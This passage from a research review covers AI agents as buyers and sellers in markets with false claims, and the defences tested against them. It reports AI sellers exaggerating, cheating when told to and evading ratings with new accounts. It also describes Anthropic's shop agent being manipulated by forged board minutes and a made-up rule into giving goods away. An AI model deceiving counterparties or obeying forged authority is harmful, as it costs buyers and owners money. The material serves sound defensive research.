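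The fifth model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, went much further. About half of the data fields in its descriptions did not appear in the sample output it had seen. Its sellers also copied their most popular rivals until the descriptions were nearly the same.

| Platform | Success with the original descriptions | Success after severe exaggeration | Success if buyers choose at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 88–89% | 29–31% | 28% |
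| Instagram | 74–80% | 40% | 35% |

Buyers in these markets picked the first tool listed 61% to 79% of the time. A more capable buyer would have done no better with the same information, because nobody can tell a good tool from a useless one when both have the same description.

Tang and colleagues also separated inaccuracy from something closer to dishonesty. They counted the claims that a tool failed to live up to, and separately the claims that the seller's own sample contradicted. In the second case the seller had seen evidence against its claim, but this is only indirect evidence of intent, since a model can misread a sample. But when the researchers added one sentence asking sellers to claim only what their tools returned, Gemini's exaggeration became mild, so it was able to describe the tools more accurately. This remedy depends on the seller's owner, because a dishonest owner would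 leave the sentence out.

The buyers had less information than most real agents would have. They saw no prices, brand names or usage figures, and they did not remember from one question to the next which tools had failed them.

### Why ranking by claims selects liars

Under severe exaggeration, Tang's buyers did about as well as if they had chosen at random, but an agent that ranks suppliers by their claims can do even worse. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, simulated ten suppliers with true quality scores between 0.45 and 0.95. Seven reported their scores almost exactly. The other three added 0.35 to 0.45, which put their claims above everyone else's. Over 100 tasks, a buyer that always chose the highest claimed score got an average quality of 0.55, compared with 0.68 for choosing at random and 0.95 for choosing by true quality.

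Liars can claim whatever it takes to rank above honest suppliers, whose claims are limited to what they deliver. A buyer that always picks the highest claim will therefore pick a liar whenever a liar claims more than the best honest supplier, however many good suppliers there are.

Choosing the supplier with the highest self-reported score is worse than choosing at random only if the lie is large. Suppose the best honest supplier has a quality of 0.95 and the average is 0.68. A below-average supplier can rank first only by adding more than 0.95 − 0.68 = 0.27 to its score, as all three liars did. A supplier that adds 0.15 ranks first only if its true quality is above 0.80, so a buyer who believes the lie still does better than average.

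Prakash varied the share of suppliers who lied, the size of their lies and the number of suppliers. Ranking suppliers by their claims did worse than choosing at random in 10 of 36 combinations, mostly those where at least 30% of suppliers lied and the lies were medium or large. Self-reported scores can therefore be worth using when lies are small or rare.

Careless errors do less damage than deliberate lies, because weak suppliers have the most to gain from lying. Suppose ten suppliers all have a true quality of 0.70 and make random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the ten claims will be about 0.78 on average, so the buyer will be disappointed, but no other choice would have been better. If the suppliers differ in quality, a random error is as likely to raise a good supplier's claim as a bad one's, and ranking by claims will usually still work better than choosing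 at random.

The score of 0.95 shows the value of perfect information, because the simulated buyer sees each supplier's true quality. Prakash calls that condition "attested", but a real attestation can be wrong, as the pollution audits in Gujarat showed.

Prakash also ran ten reasoning tasks with real models: Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku, and a second Haiku limited to answers of one or two sentences. The limited Haiku had the highest claimed score. Claude Sonnet graded the answers out of ten.

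| How the buyer chose | Model chosen | Average grade |
|---|---|---|
| By claimed score | Limited Haiku every time | 8.90 |
| At random | A mix | 9.30 |
| By attested score | Sonnet every time | 9.30 |

This only weakly supports the simulation. Choosing Sonnet every time was no better than choosing at random. If the random choices were split evenly among the three models and each performed at its usual level, the ordinary Haiku would have needed a grade of about 9.7 to produce that average, well above the supposedly best model. Luck or the grading is a more likely explanation. Sonnet also graded its own work, and a difference of 0.4 over ten tasks could easily be chance.

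An earlier experiment, in *LDP* (Prakash, 2026), tested an agent that combines several answers instead of choosing one supplier. A model merged the opinions of three others on 15 tasks, and a different model graded the results out of ten. The merged answers averaged 7.85 without confidence scores. Adding accurate confidence scores didn't help, as the average was 7.65. When one source had a falsely high confidence of 0.99, the average fell to 6.85.

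The false score was also marked as verified, so the experiment tested a forged check as well as an inflated claim. An agent might give less weight to a score marked as unverified. The result is also uncertain because the grades varied widely. If the groups are treated as independent, the difference between 7.85 and 6.85 is only about 1.2 standard errors.

### An inspection that repeats the label

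*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a second-hand market in which 100 agents buy and sell items such as phones and cameras. Its buyers have an inspection step, whereas Tang's buyers had no way to check a claim. The researchers used the model under test for 20 of the agents and ran the market for seven simulated days. They told every agent to list only items it owned and to describe them truthfully. In some runs, they also told the 20 agents to get money out of other traders, for example by selling goods they didn't have.

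The table shows how often a seller's agreed deals went through even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than the seller had stated.

| Seller's model | Ordinary instructions | Instructions to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.5% |
| All five | 15.4% | 33.4% |

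Under ordinary instructions, most of the problems look careless. In 58 cases, a seller promised one item to several buyers and the sales went through. In nine other cases, the seller didn't own the goods or had overstated their condition. When sellers were instructed to cheat, the number of cases of this second kind rose to 203. GPT-5.5 hardly changed its behaviour, so a buyer facing a dishonest owner would be much safer if the owner's agent ran on GPT-5.5 than on GPT-5.4.

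In the runs with cheating, the buyers inspected the item before confirming 356 of the 370 bad deals. The inspection returned only the quality value stored with the listing, not the separate record of what the seller really had. In the terms used for containers, the buyers had a high inspection rate but a sensitivity close to zero.

Wang and colleagues also calculated what the tested agents would have earned if every inspection had revealed the problem and the buyer had then refused the item. Average weekly earnings would have fallen from $20 to $17.65 under ordinary instructions, and from $33 to $18.18 when the agents cheated. Inspections that worked would therefore have removed nearly all the extra profit from cheating, even without a fine.

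### Forged papers in an office shop

Two field trials tested an agent with people who had a reason to lie to it. In 2025, Anthropic let a version of its Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop for its staff. The agent found products, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5.

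During a vote on a name for the shop's AI manager, an employee told Claudius that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius believed this, although the employee gave no evidence. After someone suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that a staff member called Mihir was now the actual chief executive. The people running the trial had to step in.

Anthropic then lent the shop to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. The reporter Joanna Stern wrote a first-hand account, which To Vima republished. In the first version, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, a journalist made up a company rule, told Claudius that it had broken the rule, and demanded that it stop charging. Claudius cut every price to zero. The shop was soon more than $1,000 in debt, partly because Claudius had also bought a PlayStation 5 and given it away.

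The second version used Sonnet 4.5 and added an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to supervise Claudius. It went well until a journalist produced two fake documents, a PDF about the shop's legal status and the minutes of a board meeting. According to the minutes, the board had suspended the chief executive's powers and stopped all for-profit sales. Claudius passed this on to Seymour Cash, which accepted it after some discussion, and the shop made everything free again.

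A second agent could not independently confirm the board's decision, because it ran on the same model as Claudius and had heard about the decision from Claudius. In Anthropic's own offices, this second agent had approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. The supposed board members would also have been unreliable sources, since they were the forger's colleagues and stood to get free snacks too. Anthropic or Andon Labs, the start-up that set up the shop, could have exposed the forgery with a one-line reply.

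Even if Claudius rarely believed false claims, that might not have been enough to protect the shop. Nearly 70 journalists had access to it. If each had tried one false story with a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would have been 76% (1 − 0.98⁷⁰), and one success was enough to make everything free for everyone. Claudius's actual rate is unknown because nobody counted the false claims it rejected.

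The shop was also an unusually easy target. The staff were trying to break it, and Anthropic told Stern that the model had fewer safeguards than the ones its customers use. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that long conversations had weakened the effect of the original instructions. Newer models may do better, but agents in similar roles are becoming more common. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the project had led to AI-run stores and cafes within a year.

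One change that did help in the second phase was requiring Claudius to look up prices and delivery dates with its research tools before quoting them. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, which were more realistic. The rule mainly corrected the agent's own careless optimism, and it didn't cover documents such as board minutes.

### Labels that avoid attention

All of these tests measured money or the quality of work. Magentic Marketplace came closest to testing physical safety. Some of its restaurants claimed a top health rating or warned of food poisoning at a rival, but the researchers measured who got paid. Every warning was false, so an agent that ignored all warnings would have looked perfectly safe, although it would also have ignored a warning about a real outbreak.

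The false claims in these tests were also mostly boasts, which sellers wanted an agent to notice. A shipper who labels batteries "hand tools" wants to avoid notice, and an agent won't learn to suspect that label by learning to distrust a restaurant that calls itself the best in the city. The nearest equivalent was the BazaarBench seller who accepted a second buyer's offer without mentioning the first, which buyers had little chance of noticing.

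A buyer's agent also gets more feedback than a stowage planner. It can usually see that a tool has failed to answer its question and could avoid that tool next time, whereas the planner rarely finds out that a label was false.

Researchers could test how agents handle false labels by having them plan where to put containers on a simulated ship when a few of the cargo declarations are false. The agents could pay to open some of the containers. A careful agent would spend part of its inspection budget on containers with no declared hazard, especially those it plans to put deep in a hold, where a fire would be hardest to fight.

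## Defences tested for agents that rely on claims

A dishonest publisher can validly sign a false Agent Card, so signatures are more useful when they come from someone other than the publisher.

### Evidence from someone other than the seller

*AgentFacts* (Grogan, 2025) proposes a standard description for agents in which different authorities sign different sections. A cybersecurity firm might sign the section on security, and a compliance consultancy the section on regulations. Each signature gives its date, what it covers and how confident the signer is. Sections can also expire, which would help with labels that were true when written but no longer are.

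In Grogan's example of a financial-analysis agent, the provider delivers the description with the signatures already in it. If the provider also chose and paid the consultancy, its signature may be little more reliable than the audits that Gujarat's plants bought for themselves. A small honest provider may also be unable to afford independent checks.

*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) tests a narrower idea called proof-carrying messages. Suppose one agent asks another to refund $120 on an order, and says that a manager, Alice, approved refunds of up to $200. Normally the second agent has only the first agent's word for this. With PCM, the first agent's actions go through a separate program, the signer, which keeps a log that the agent can't edit. The signer recorded Alice's approval when she gave it. The agent attaches that record to its message, and the receiver checks that the record comes from the log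 and matches the claim, then marks the claim as proven, unproven or failed. A claim that rests only on the agent's own report can never be marked as proven.

Ghosh made 926 messages from real software tests, web requests, file changes and approvals. Of these, 712 were lies.

| What the receiver checks | Lies accepted, of 712 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (plain A2A) | 712 |
| A signed Agent Card | 712 |
| Three existing standards together, for payment approvals, evidence logs and signed messages | 365 |
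| PCM | 10 |

PCM rejected 626 lies and let another 76 through marked as unproven. The receiver is safe from those 76 only if it doesn't act on them. Ghosh chose the types of lie and built the rival systems from their published specifications, so the gap between PCM and those systems could be smaller in practice.

All ten lies that PCM accepted were claims that had once been true. In five, software tests passed, someone changed the code, the tests failed, and the sender cited the earlier pass. In the other five, the sender cited an old version of a file. A receiver can guard against this by refusing old evidence. Ghosh also plans a version of PCM in which the sender must include every record since the event it cites.

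PCM placed only a small burden on honest senders. It rejected two of 83 honest messages because it treated a "page not found" reply as a failure to reach the website. It marked another 12 as unproven because the senders hadn't stated that the approval covered the exact request. Honest senders also have to wait about a second for the log to update.

PCM works well against an agent that is confused or has followed an injected instruction, because such an agent can't change the log. It offers little protection against a dishonest company that runs its own signer. The log also contains only what reaches the signer. If a shipper's agent types "hand tools" into a booking form, PCM could prove that a manager approved those words, but not that the container holds hand tools.

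### Software that reads Agent Cards

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built SecCard, which examines an Agent Card before an agent acts on it. It checks the format, then applies fixed rules to detect hidden characters, unsupported boasts and skills that don't fit the agent's stated purpose. A language model also reads the card and rates it as benign, suspicious or malicious. This model has no tools or memory, so a malicious instruction in the card can do no more than make it give a wrong rating.

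To test the language model's ratings, the researchers made ten altered copies of each of 60 harmless real cards, one copy for each type of attack in their list. GPT-5.5 caught 97.0% of the altered cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals. The 310 cards they had found online were harder to rate. Two people had read those cards and judged 28 untrustworthy.

| Model reading the cards | Untrustworthy cards caught, of 28 | Harmless cards flagged, of 282 |
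|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 23 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 129 |

An honest provider's chance of rejection therefore depends heavily on which model a customer uses. With Claude Haiku 4.5, that chance would be nearly one in two.

These figures measure how well SecCard spots cards that look deceptive. The two people who judged the real cards also had only the text, and nobody tested whether the agents could do what they advertised. A careful reader can recognise manipulation in one real card's claim that its agent "should be the top recommendation" for certain cryptocurrency questions. But the text alone doesn't show whether a route planner's claim to use real-time traffic data is true. A dishonest provider could also run drafts of a card through similar software until one passed.

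### Limits on who may say what

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, studied false claims about competitors. In their main example, a coding agent chooses between two software packages, connreef and poolwarden. The records show that connreef has 69 times as many weekly downloads and was updated 14 months more recently. But the agent installs poolwarden, whose description falsely says that connreef is no longer developed and that poolwarden has replaced it.

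The researchers tried 72 such pairs on an agent running on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and the false sentence changed the agent's choice every time. Adding a valid signature to the false description only reduced this to 69 of 72, and in half of the replies the agent cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. Telling the agent who made the claim, as in "poolwarden states", made no difference. Also warning it that nobody had checked statements about other packages reduced the number to 51.

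The researchers later tested 13 other models, and the results varied widely. The false sentence never misled GPT-5.5, but it misled Claude Opus 5 in 10 of 24 cases and Mistral Nemo in 63 of 72.

Labelling the speaker didn't work, so Louck and colleagues built a check that filters descriptions by the speaker's identity before the agent chooses. A separate model looks in each description for claims about other packages on the list. Publishers are allowed to describe their own packages, and the package registry can mark a package as obsolete. If a publisher makes a claim about someone else's package, the software deletes that sentence without having to determine whether the claim is true. The registry has a record of who owns each package, but it may have no way to find out whether a project's developers have stopped work.

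This check stopped 130 of the 131 attacks that had succeeded against two models. It changed none of 348 choices between pairs of honest packages, although it deleted text in three of the pairs. By the rule of three, the true rate of changed choices is probably below 1%.

Honest publishers sometimes compare their products with others. The check flagged one publisher's claim that its package "runs faster" than the one it replaces, and losing that sentence does little harm. Losing a true warning that another package has a security hole would matter more, and the check would delete it unless the registry had authorised the person giving it. A registry could authorise well-known security teams, but the check would still delete a warning from an unknown researcher who found the hole first.

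The check doesn't cover what sellers say about their own goods. The one attack that got through included a second sentence praising the attacker's own package. A cargo declaration consists entirely of such claims. The shipper is entitled to say what is in the container, but also saves money by lying about it.

### Deposits on claims

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, tested warrants for sellers' claims about their own goods. Their simulated market, TruthMarketTwin, had ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o. Sellers could make high-quality or low-quality goods and advertise them as either, and buyers learned the true quality only after paying. In one version, sellers could attach a warrant to a listing. A buyer who received worse goods than promised could then pay $1 to challenge the listing and collect the seller's deposit, which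 was $8 for a claim of high quality.

The seller's profit on each item is:

profit = price for the advertised quality − cost of the true quality − any deposit lost

| Item advertised as high quality | Price | Cost | Deposit lost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | $8 | $4 | $0 | $4 |
| False, without a successful challenge | $8 | $2 | $0 | $6 |
| False, with a successful challenge | $8 | $2 | $8 | −$2 |

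If buyers successfully challenge a share *p* of false warranted listings, each such listing earns the seller 6 − 8*p* dollars on average. This is less than the $4 from an honest listing when *p* is above one quarter, a threshold equivalent to the threshold inspection rate for shippers. Buyers have good reason to challenge because they already know the goods are bad and can get $8 for $1.

The average number of deceptive sales per run fell from 45.8 without warrants (about 13% of all sales) to 14.0 with them (about 3%). Sellers' total profit rose by about a third because they made far more high-quality goods. Each average comes from only five runs, which varied a lot.

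Warrants worked surprisingly well, given that they were optional and the buyers bought everything on offer. A seller that cared only about profit would have left its false listings without a warrant and earned $6 on each. The GPT-4o sellers were more honest than that even without warrants, but other sellers may not be. Against a more calculating seller, warrants work only if buyers refuse to pay the high price for a claim without one.

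Price pressure also weakened the effect of warrants. In one test, the researchers told sellers that competitors had cut prices by 18% to 25%. Sellers then made 8.0 deceptive sales per run with warrants and 9.8 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Deposits cost honest sellers money even when they get them back. A simulated seller had $18 to spend per round, enough to make four high-quality items. If the deposits came out of the same $18, it could make and warrant only one. For a shipper, tying up $15,000 during a 30-day voyage would cost about $100 per container at 8% interest. The shipper could also lose the whole deposit over an honest mistake.

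A deposit would help with the trading company that has only $2,000 in the bank, because the carrier would already hold the money when it found a lie. But the deposit wouldn't make lies easier to find. The simulated buyers discovered the true quality of everything they bought, whereas a carrier usually delivers a container without looking inside. The consignee opens it, but is unlikely to report a shipper for sending the batteries it ordered.

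### Ratings and suspicious buyers

Ratings let buyers warn each other. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a used-car market with twelve sellers and twelve buyers over 50 rounds. One dishonest operator ran several seller accounts and advertised poor cars as better ones. In each round, a buyer saw up to five listings with the sellers' ratings and could buy one car or none. Buyers then voted on how accurate the description was, and a seller's rating was the share of its last ten votes that were positive.

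When three of the twelve accounts were dishonest, they took less than 5% of the revenue, and when nine were, they took 10% to 17%, depending on the buyers' model. Buyers therefore avoided most of the bad cars even when three-quarters of the sellers were lying. They also bought less, as bids fell from about ten per round to six. The drop in bids doesn't separate bad cars they rightly refused from good ones they were afraid to buy.

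Honest sellers kept nearly perfect ratings, while the dishonest accounts' ratings fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, but buyers didn't use this difference consistently. Karten and colleagues therefore warned buyers that some sellers lie, listed the usual prices for each level of quality, and told them to weigh the description against the seller's rating and their own experience. With six dishonest accounts and buyers running on Gemini 3 Flash, these instructions cut the dishonest accounts' share of revenue by about 30% with little effect on the amount of trade. But they give a buyer no warning sign to look for when a false description comes with a normal price and a good rating.

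A seller can also escape a bad rating by opening a new account. In Agent Bazaar, the operator closed any account whose rating fell below 0.3 and opened a new one, which started at 0.8. The researchers programmed that behaviour, but the GPT-4o sellers that Lei and colleagues studied chose it themselves, returning under a new identity about 11 times per run. A market can discourage this by giving newcomers a low rating, but honest newcomers would then struggle to make their first sales.

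An account can also keep a good rating after its agent stops behaving well. In BazaarBench, Wang and colleagues let every account trade for 30 days under ordinary instructions before telling some of the agents to cheat. Those agents kept their accounts' histories, so a buyer who looked up a cheating seller could find a record from before the cheating began.

Ratings also work only if buyers find out what they bought, so they would do little about undeclared batteries that arrive without a fire.

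### When nobody can check the claim

When an agent has no log to consult, no affordable inspection and no useful record of the seller, it can assume that the item is hazardous, limit the damage a false claim could do, or refuse the deal.

Carriers now treat all charcoal as dangerous goods, because the IMDG Code no longer exempts charcoal that passes a test. The same approach can be applied to other cargo using the earlier example, in which 100 of 10,000 bookings are false and the screening tool flags 575, including 80 of the false ones. Suppose that handling a container as dangerous goods costs $500 and prevents the average loss of $50,000 from a false label. Handling all 10,000 bookings this way would cost $5 million and save $5 million, for no net saving, and honest shippers would bear 99% of the cost. Handling only the flagged bookings this way would cost about $290,000 and save $4 million,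 but the shippers of the 495 honest bookings among them would still pay $500 each unnecessarily.

The agent can reduce this burden by dropping the assumption when an honest party supplies good evidence, such as a data sheet that comes directly from the manufacturer. Until then, it should treat the claim as unproven instead of false. PCM makes this distinction, and when Ghosh removed the evidence from 60 honest messages, it marked all of them as unproven and rejected none.

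An agent can go ahead with a deal if it limits the damage a false claim could do. If Alice has approved refunds of up to $200, a lying agent can't use that approval to get $500, whatever it claims. The drawback is that an honest customer who is owed $250 has to wait for a person to approve the refund. A buyer's agent could order five parts before it orders 500, or run an unfamiliar tool on a copy of the user's files. Trial orders are weaker protection than they seem, because a seller can send five good parts to win the large order and then fill that order with bad ones. The agent should also split the large order into batches and test some parts from each before paying for the next.

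Refusing is the safest choice and usually the least useful. Louck and colleagues compared their check with two less selective defences. One deletes everything that sellers write and leaves only the registry's own data. The other is a strict setting of CaMeL, a security system that tracks where information comes from. This setting refuses to install any package whose name came from the catalogue, so it refused every package in this test.

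| Defence | Successful attacks stopped, of 131 | Honest choices changed or blocked, of 348 |
|---|---|---|
| Delete sentences about rivals | 130 | 0 |
| Delete everything sellers write | 131 | 40 |
| Refuse names from the catalogue | 131 | 348 |

Refusal makes sense when the possible loss is large and permanent and the agent can't limit it. For example, an agent should refuse to run an unknown tool labelled "read-only" on the only copy of a firm's accounts, unless it can make another copy first.

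The agent should accept declared hazards on terms that cover the risk, because refusing every seller who admits to one encourages others to hide theirs. It should refuse sellers who offer no evidence for a reassuring claim when being wrong would be disastrous.
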